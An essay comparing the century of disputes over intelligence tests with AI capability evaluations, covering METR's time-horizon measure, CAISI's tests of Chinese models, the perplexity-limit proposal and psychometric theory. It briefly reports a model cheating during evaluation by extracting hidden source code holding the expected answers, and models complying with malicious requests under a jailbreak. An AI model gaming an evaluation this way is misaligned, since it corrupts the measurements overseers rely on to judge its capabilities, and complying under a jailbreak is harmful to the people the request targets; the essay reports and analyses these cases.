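# What contested intelligence research teaches about keeping AI capability evaluations credible

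## Intelligence tests and AI capability evaluations

An intelligence test is a set of mental tasks that an examiner gives a person under standard conditions to measure an ability that nobody can observe directly. An AI capability evaluation similarly tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it usually does or should do. Psychologists have been building intelligence tests since 1905, and scientists, judges, legislators and journalists have argued over the results for most of that time. Evaluations of general-purpose AI systems are much newer, but companies already consult them before releasing a model, and people dispute them on some of the same grounds.

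Intelligence researchers have had a century to learn why people accept or reject scores they dislike. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace resistance to testing to the 1920s and connect it with the field's early ties to eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling who has children. How useful that experience is to people who test AI depends on how similar the two kinds of measurement are.

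### How an IQ score is made

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon made the first intelligence test in France, to pick out children who needed special schooling. Modern tests, like theirs, combine different kinds of tasks. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes one with up to 15 tasks, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and digit span, in which the person repeats a string of digits they have just heard. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and many researchers take the total score to reflect the g factor, a statistical summary of that tendency. The variety matters because any single task also draws on something narrower, such as schooling.

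A count of right answers means little by itself, since the publisher could have written easier questions. So the publisher first gives the test to a norm sample, a large group that resembles the population in age, sex, schooling and so on. Say that the 30-year-olds in this sample average 50 points, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. A 30-year-old who gets 58 points is then 0.8 standard deviations above average. By convention the average becomes 100 and the standard deviation 15:

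$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{58 - 50}{10} = 112$$

If scores follow the usual bell curve, that is higher than about 79 percent of people of the same age. (Real tests rescale the score on each task before adding the scores up, but the principle is the same.) If the norm sample had averaged 54, the same answers would have earned an IQ of 106. An IQ is a person's place among other people, not an amount of intelligence in the way that 80 kilograms is an amount of mass, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

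Psychologists want a test score to have reliability, which is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the measurement, and validity, which is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the score. If Portuguese-speaking engineers in their first year of English lessons took an English vocabulary test on Monday and again on Friday, their scores would probably barely change, so the test would be reliable. It may well also be a valid measure of their English vocabulary. But if their employer interpreted the same scores as a measure of how well they reason, that interpretation would not be valid.

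On this view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies this idea from psychology to machine learning and expresses it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. Anyone drawing the inference has to state A and collect evidence for and against it. For the engineers, A would have to include the assumption that every test-taker has had the same chance to learn English, which is false.

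### How an AI capability evaluation is made

The simplest AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, in which a system identifies handwritten digits in small images. The score is the share it gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87 percent. Testing a system that can write and debug software for hours requires a more elaborate setup. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests such systems.

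METR starts with a set of over a hundred self-contained problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. It then works on elicitation, which means setting up the prompts, tools, computing budget and other conditions that draw out a system's best performance. A language model alone only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results, and adjusts the setup on a small separate group of tasks. METR then runs the system six independent times on every task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in all.

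Scoring is mostly automatic, but METR also looks for runs in which the model cheated to get the right result, and human reviewers decide how to score them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the final number depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those runs. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

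The last ingredient is a human baseline. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience, on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and falls back on expert estimates. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results, which one can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

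where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *β* controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the system's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time.

People easily misread this number. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the system works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human is a capable newcomer to the project, not someone who knows it well. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a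 third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and the best public model then had a horizon of about an hour. AXRP's *47* (January 2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, used the figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The latest value comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as roughly a work week of human time, doubling about every 3.6 months. That figure is based on a new, harder task set, which METR needed because measurements above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable.

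That figure is probably less reliable than the trend, because the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates, as Faisal also notes. Human times were already the weak part of the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time-horizon data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even the doubling time could shift if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR.

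### Credibility and truth

Even if METR's latest figure were exactly right, some informed people would not believe it. A result is credible, in the sense used here, when informed people who would have preferred a different result accept it as evidence. Credibility depends on what people can see of how the result was produced and on whom they trust, so a result can have either truth or credibility without the other.

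A company might test its own model, correctly find that it would not help someone build a bomb, and still fail to convince outsiders, because the company profits from that answer and no outsider can repeat the test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) solves only part of this problem. METR is an outside body, and Anthropic showed it much internal information. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, which may well be correct, but a sceptic cannot check how METR reached them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

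Some readers did trust METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Within a week, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had moved their dates earlier because of it (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters' trust is a mild test of METR's credibility, since they already expected fast progress.

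A conclusion can also win belief without good evidence, as one did before the first intelligence test. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English polymath Francis Galton listed eminent men who had eminent relatives and concluded that children inherit talent as they inherit physical traits. Clauser and colleagues observe that he was too quick to discount the advantages that such families also pass on, and that his cousin Charles Darwin appears to have missed the problem. In an admiring letter, Darwin told Galton that he had always thought that men, except for fools, differed far more in zeal and hard work than in intellect, but that the book had converted him. Galton's family lists could not establish whether talent is inherited, and they would have persuaded Darwin just as well if the conclusion had been false. Credibility is worth pursuing only through methods that would also have exposed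 such an error.

### Where the two fields are alike

Intelligence tests and AI capability evaluations both measure an ability indirectly, through tasks that stand in for it, and researchers in both fields disagree about what that ability is. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and praises, as "open-minded" does. People who choose the tasks for an IQ test are also deciding which abilities are worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that people who assemble benchmarks do the same.

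The units of measurement are also doubtful in both fields. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that AI has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius always means the same extra heat. Intelligence has no such scale either. The time horizon is measured in hours, which are real units, but they measure task length, and an extra hour need not require the same extra ability at every point on the scale.

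A model can score well on benchmarks and still disappoint at real work. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an index that combines many benchmark scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the index's top two models on Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. He used AI companies' own data on internal work to find the task length at which their models succeed 80 percent of the time. According to Faisal, this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates were converted from Epoch's index to METR's scale, so conversion error may explain some of the gap, but it would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

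Intelligence tests and AI evaluations also both influence decisions. British schools once used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. AI scores inform decisions about releasing models. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, and the assessment went into the system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. Once a score affects a decision, people with an interest in the outcome start to care how the score was produced.

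### Where they differ

A child who takes the same test six times in a week gets better at that particular test. An AI model can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so an evaluator can run it six times per task or, with enough money, thousands of times. Repetition makes random error easy to reduce, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen task or an incorrect figure for how long the task takes a human.

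AI systems also change much faster than people do. Psychologists could argue for decades about one test because the population taking it changed slowly. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. At that rate, the best horizon would have grown by about a third between 23 September 2026, when METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, and 9 November, when it published them. Evaluators also lack a norm sample, because the leading models are few, come from a handful of companies and are built in similar ways.

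Access is perhaps the largest difference. A psychologist who doubts a finding about people can test other people, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and that permission comes with terms. Anthropic did not pay for METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2, but it could review and edit METR's draft summary, and METR then approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR see the model's raw written reasoning, which is unusually useful to an evaluator, and in exchange OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

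Finally, someone who loses a school place because of a wrong IQ score can appeal or sue, but an AI system has no rights and cannot contest its score. A wrong AI score can instead harm users, competitors and the public, who usually have no part in the test.

All this limits what anyone can infer about AI from the history of intelligence testing. Arguments about what a score supports should carry over fairly well, because they depend only on the measurement being indirect. Rules meant to protect test-takers need a new justification where there is no test-taker to protect. Some remedies worked in psychology because researchers had access to the data and years to apply them. The same remedies may come too late for a model that its developer replaces within months, or may never get started if the developer withholds the data. A remedy's success in psychology is therefore a good reason to try it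 on AI evaluations, but only weak evidence that it will work.

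## How a measurement dispute becomes a political dispute

Specialists can argue about a test for decades without attracting public attention. The disputes over intelligence tests that did reach newspapers and legislatures mostly went through four steps. First, someone tied test scores to a decision, such as which immigrants to admit. Second, some groups stood to gain or lose by the scores. Third, people began to associate the experts who discussed the scores with one side, sometimes against the experts' wishes. Finally, readers judged new findings by who had written them, and better evidence no longer changed many minds.

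### The Army tests and the mental age of 13

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, persuaded the Army to let psychologists test its recruits. They tested about 1.7 million men in under two years. Men who could read English took Army Alpha, a timed written test with arithmetic problems, analogies and general knowledge questions. The rest took Army Beta, which used mazes and incomplete pictures and had examiners mime the instructions. Each man got a letter grade meant to help officers place him. Many officers ignored the grades, and the Army dropped the programme soon after the war.

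The tests became famous for a number in Yerkes's official report of 1921, which put the average white recruit's mental age at about 13. A mental age of 10 means doing as well as the average ten-year-old. To express the scores as mental ages, Yerkes's staff had some recruits also take the Stanford–Binet, Lewis Terman's American version of Binet's test, and used their results to convert everyone else's. Terman had put the average adult at a mental age of 16. Psychologists at the time called an adult with a mental age of 8 to 12 a "moron", so the average American seemed to be only just above that level.

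Terman set the average adult's mental age at 16 based on a small group of Californians. When over a million men from across the country averaged 13 on that scale, the most likely explanation was that the scale was wrong for adults.

Yerkes's report also gave averages by country of birth, about 11 for men born in Italy and 10.7 for men born in Poland. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, reanalysed these data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) and found that immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States. Those who had lived there for over 20 years did about as well as men born in the country. Brigham concluded that recent immigrants came from inferior stock and called for more selective immigration, although the test included questions about American brands and baseball players and so could have partly measured familiarity with American life. In 1930,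 six years after the 1924 immigration law, he retracted the study and wrote that it had been without foundation.

### Lippmann against Terman

In 1922 the popular writer Lothrop Stoddard wrote that the average mental age of Americans was only about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann answered with six articles in *The New Republic*. He compared Stoddard's claim to saying that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long. Lippmann thought the tests might help schools group pupils, but he saw no evidence that they measured a fixed, inherited intelligence. He feared that schools that believed they did would give up on children with low scores.

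Terman's reply that December was mostly sarcasm. He compared Lippmann to people who denied evolution or thought the earth was flat, and said psychologists had no reason to debate the validity of their tests with him. Lippmann was right about the average mental age, but readers who knew no statistics had to decide which man to trust, and Terman, who had the professional standing, encouraged them to decide by credentials.

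### Did the tests shape the 1924 immigration law?

The Immigration Act of 1924 set each country's yearly quota at 2 percent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans arrived. In *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974), the psychologist Leon Kamin argued that the Army intelligence test data had helped bring about this limit, and he quoted witnesses and written submissions that had presented such data to congressional committees. Stephen Jay Gould went further in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), writing that the Army results came up continually in the congressional debates.

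Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein checked the record for *American Psychologist* in 1983. They found almost nothing about intelligence tests in hundreds of pages of floor debate and nothing in the Act itself. None of the leading testers had testified. They also found that psychologists as a group had not thought their results supported such a law.

This evidence contradicts Gould's claim about the debates, but it is consistent with Kamin's weaker claim that campaigners used the Army data to lobby Congress. It is harder to say how much the lobbying mattered, since an idea can influence legislators who never cite it. But Congress had already passed quotas by nationality in May 1921, before the Army results were widely known, and restrictionists had by then been campaigning for decades. The 1924 law would probably have passed without the tests, which gave its supporters a scientific-sounding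 argument for something they already wanted.

The stronger version of the story spread anyway. *Abusing Standardized Testing*, a 1982 commentary in Education Week, stated as fact that the country had "based" its immigration policy on false conclusions from tests. The later correction came from Herrnstein, whom many critics of testing already distrusted. He had faced protests since 1971, when he wrote about IQ and social class in *The Atlantic*. Kamin was the best-known critic of research on the inheritance of IQ. Each man reached the conclusion his own side would have expected. This was still one of the easier disagreements to settle, because anyone with access to a library could check what Congress had said.

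### The reaction to Jensen

*The IQ Controversy, the Media and Public Policy* (Snyderman and Rothman, 1988) reports that experts and the informed public widely agreed in the 1950s that IQ tests could measure intelligence. That agreement broke down in public in 1969, when Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, published an article in the *Harvard Educational Review*. He began by saying that compensatory education, meaning extra schooling for disadvantaged children, had apparently failed, then argued that genes explained most of the variation in IQ and might explain part of the gap between Black and white Americans.

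Both claims bore on decisions people were making at the time. The federal government had launched Head Start, its preschool programme for poor children, only four years earlier, and courts were ordering Southern schools to desegregate. William Brazziel, an educator in Virginia, wrote to the journal that lawyers resisting desegregation had quoted Jensen heavily in a federal court five days after the state's newspapers covered the article. In the 1920s, testers' figures had taken years to reach the people who wanted to use them.

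Scholars published 29 rebuttals to Jensen's article. Students burned him in effigy and sent him death threats, and the journal at one point refused to supply reprints. The press also picked up the word "Jensenism". Once a claim carries a person's name, people can judge it by their opinion of that person without reading the work behind it, which in Jensen's case ran to 123 pages.

### Cronbach's explanation

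Lee Cronbach, a Stanford psychologist who had written a response to Jensen, tried to explain these episodes in *Five Decades of Public Controversy Over Mental Testing* (1975). In his view, testers believed they were making society more efficient and did not notice they were also taking a position on how society should distribute opportunities. They also brought academic habits into public argument. A scholar may propose a hypothesis and qualify it several pages later, but a journalist or a lawyer can repeat the hypothesis without the qualification. Cronbach thought the mood of the time also mattered a great deal. Almost everyone in the 1920s favoured testing in schools, he wrote, and the controversies came from incautious interpretations by testers and, even more, by popular writers.

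This explanation fits Terman, who treated Lippmann's articles as an amateur's attack on a technical subject, when much of what worried Lippmann was how schools would use the scores. It also fits the 1924 law, since the public mood preceded the test results. But it understates the psychologists' responsibility. Yerkes published the averages by nationality, and Brigham drew the policy conclusion from them. Jensen's opening sentence passed judgement on a kind of public programme, and readers understood it correctly. More careful writing might have reduced the anger, but a parent whose child stood to lose a Head Start place had reason to object even without misunderstanding anything.

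Cronbach's account also barely covers how experts end up on a side. In *A Valedictory*, a 1994 talk, he describes being hired by lawyers defending an employment case to reanalyse some research. They kept his name secret so that the plaintiffs would not know whom to subpoena, and named him as an expert witness only after reading his report and finding that it helped them. Cronbach says that they wanted a candid report and were not bribing him, and the evidence was strong enough that the other side settled. Still, if lawyers routinely do this, the public hears only from experts whose findings suit whoever hired them. Those experts may all be honest, but it is still fairly reasonable for a reader to discount their testimony because of who called them.

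### American tests of Chinese models

In AI, a government tied the measurement to a national rivalry before anyone had run the tests. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI tests AI models for the US government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

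CAISI found that the gap between the best American model and the best DeepSeek model was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. When requests used a common jailbreak, a phrasing meant to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports scores of 40 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 74 percent for GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This measure is the easiest to dispute because it counts only one government's narratives.

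Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, as Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). LaHood had been promoting the bill since February, months before CAISI published anything, so the evaluation could help the bill but did not prompt it, which is roughly how the Army tests relate to the 1924 law. *The DeepSeek Report*, a blog post by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, said that the timing and Lutnick's rhetoric made it impossible to read the publication as a purely technical assessment, but that the findings could still be right.

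CAISI's next DeepSeek report gave critics more to check. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, concluded that the new model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models about two months old. To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from psychological testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

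$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then fits the values that best match the results. On its reporting scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260 and DeepSeek V4 got 800, which means that on a task V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The two models' scores on six of the nine benchmarks show where that gap comes from:

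| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | software | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

V4 falls far behind only on the last three. CAISI built two of these, and outsiders cannot see the tasks in PortBench or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also weights its five fields equally. It used three mathematics benchmarks but only one each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, so V4's weakest results probably counted for more than its near-perfect ones.

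All of this has an innocent explanation. Private tasks are the best protection against contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in its training data, and DeepSeek had an obvious interest in reporting the benchmarks on which it did well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found an American model cheaper, so it was at least willing to publish a less welcome result. The lag is probably real, but a Chinese reader has to take CAISI's word for the most important part of the evidence.

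A July 2026 assessment required readers to take even more on trust. CAISI and its British counterpart tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models that the institutes did not name (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A second government's involvement makes the result slightly more credible, though Britain is an American ally, and outsiders cannot repeat a comparison with unnamed models.

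Some readers on both sides have stopped relying on the scores. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likens Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and warns that they may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations cannot detect. That is technically possible, but it means that a good test result could never clear a Chinese model. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a preface that came before any of the report's numbers, the editors told readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that its purpose was to lobby for suppressing China.

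### The perplexity limit

The other dispute is between two American companies. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Text reaches a model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

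$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. A score of 0.69 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about one half, on geometric average. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

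Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He suggested that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. He argues for a general measure because, in his view, new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and nobody may be testing for the next ones. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

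OpenAI's data suggest that such a limit could apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity on OpenAI's private test set fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, a company's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five and a half months. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts that, but notes that OpenAI has admitted the test set is small.

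Within hours, Davidmanheim (2026) raised a fairness objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*: Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. An unadjusted limit would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than an equally good OpenAI model. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim agreed that it was possible but thought a good-faith proposal would not leave others to ask for it, and remarked on how quickly accounts aligned with OpenAI had supported the idea.

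Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as a limit. First, it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A Chinese news account of Kaplan's post, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives that example and covers the other two drawbacks. Second, a company could make its loss look worse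 while barely reducing the model's real ability. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

Kaplan's employer has an interest in this, since a badly designed limit would hurt it first. But his main figures concern OpenAI's models, and Zach Stein-Perlman had also raised the first two drawbacks in a comment on Davidmanheim's post the day Pachocki's article came out. The objections are therefore valid regardless of who makes them, though they count only against using perplexity as the sole limit, not against using it as one measure among several. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool, and would add measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

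So far this argument has stayed mostly technical, probably because nothing depends on the number yet. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. If governments or companies adopt a limit, each company will know how many months a change in the formula would set it back, and people will be less likely to believe its experts. Some of that distrust already exists. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that safety researchers strongly criticised Anthropic for the restrictions it placed on METR's report, and that many already saw the company as reckless.

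The American tests of Chinese models have gone further toward becoming a political dispute. Politicians have used the results to argue for a ban, and companies in both countries stand to gain or lose by them. Some people have clearly judged the findings by their source, but it is still only a prediction that most informed readers will. A better test of that prediction will come if a Chinese model takes first place on CAISI's benchmarks and the officials who praised the 2025 report have to decide whether they still trust the method.

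## From test scores to claims about intelligence

### From Binet to Terman

Lippmann's main complaint in 1922 was that nobody had shown that intelligence tests measured anything fixed or inherited. Binet had claimed much less for the French test that Terman adapted. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), he looked only at a child's present mental state, made no forecast, and left open whether the child could improve. He also wrote that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence, since mental qualities cannot be added together as lengths can. It ranked children, which was enough to choose who needed special schooling. In a 1909 passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of those who thought a person's intelligence could never increase.

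In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1916) treated scores on the same kind of scale as evidence of "original mental endowment". He wrote that about 2 percent of schoolchildren would never develop past the level of an average child of 11 or 12. He expected tests to bring tens of thousands of such people under state supervision and to reduce how many children they had.

Later in the same chapter, Terman asked whether the lower classes did worse because of their endowment or because of their homes and schools, and said that only intelligence testing could settle the question. Yet he was already treating scores as evidence of endowment. To show that a low score will never rise, researchers have to test the same people again years later. They also have to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing to show that the cause is innate, and Terman had done neither.

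Binet had made Terman's interpretation easier, though. He wanted to measure "natural intelligence" apart from schooling, so he gave children nothing to read or write, and he believed this removed the influence of what they had learned. But a child can learn a great deal at home without being able to read.

### The g factor and its rivals

Terman's reading also needed there to be one general ability for people to be endowed with. The main evidence came from the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Suppose that a large group of people takes four tests and that their scores correlate as follows (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one):

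| | Vocabulary | Analogies | Arithmetic | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Analogies | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman split each standardised score *z* into a general part, g, and a part *e* that belongs to that test alone:

$$z_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

The number λ is the test's loading, meaning how strongly it reflects g. If the separate parts are unrelated to one another and to g, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Three correlations are then enough to find the loading for vocabulary:

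$$\lambda_{\text{voc}}^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64, \qquad \lambda_{\text{voc}} = 0.8$$

Dividing the rest of the first row by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for analogies, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digit span. The two correlations not yet used can serve as a check. The model predicts 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which match the table. These numbers are invented to fit perfectly. Real ones fit only roughly, and psychologists usually add narrower factors below g. The average squared loading is 0.435, so g accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in the four tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for people. That range comes from principal components, a related method that would give 57 percent here.

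It is tempting to conclude that g is a thing in the brain that causes the scores. But Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same correlations can appear without any general cause. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 small independent elements and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 640 and analogies 490, so they share about 314 by chance. The correlation is the overlap divided by the geometric mean of the two selections:

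$$r = \frac{314}{\sqrt{640 \times 490}} \approx 0.56$$

If arithmetic uses 360 elements and digit span 250, Thomson's model reproduces the whole table.

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn arithmetic from a book. Take two abilities with independent starting potentials *K₁* and *K₂*, equally variable across people, and let each ability add a fraction *m* of its level to the other. Once growth stops,

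$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

Solving these gives a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is about 0.55 when *m* is 0.3. With more abilities, all the correlations are still positive as long as the abilities only help one another.

A table of correlations therefore cannot show which of the three models is right. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain it. The statistical pattern is very solid, and he cites research in which g scores from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. But Thomson's model predicts that too, provided each set draws on most of the elements. An experiment could help distinguish Spearman's model from van der Maas's. If someone trains only vocabulary, Spearman's model predicts no gain in arithmetic, while van der Maas's predicts some gain as the abilities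 develop.

### Construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) tried to explain how researchers could show that a score reflects a quality nobody can observe, which they called a construct. Researchers first need a theory, called a nomological network, that connects the construct to other constructs and to things they can observe. They then collect evidence by testing the theory's predictions. Construct validity is the degree to which this evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

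Their example is a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with how tense the test-takers seem to their fraternity brothers. Such agreement between different measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence. If the test instead measured how much students want to succeed at college, its scores should also correlate with vocational aims and social class, but they barely do. This is discriminant evidence, which is a weak correlation between measures of different constructs. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made both terms standard in 1959 and added that two tests can agree just because they use the same method, such as a questionnaire.

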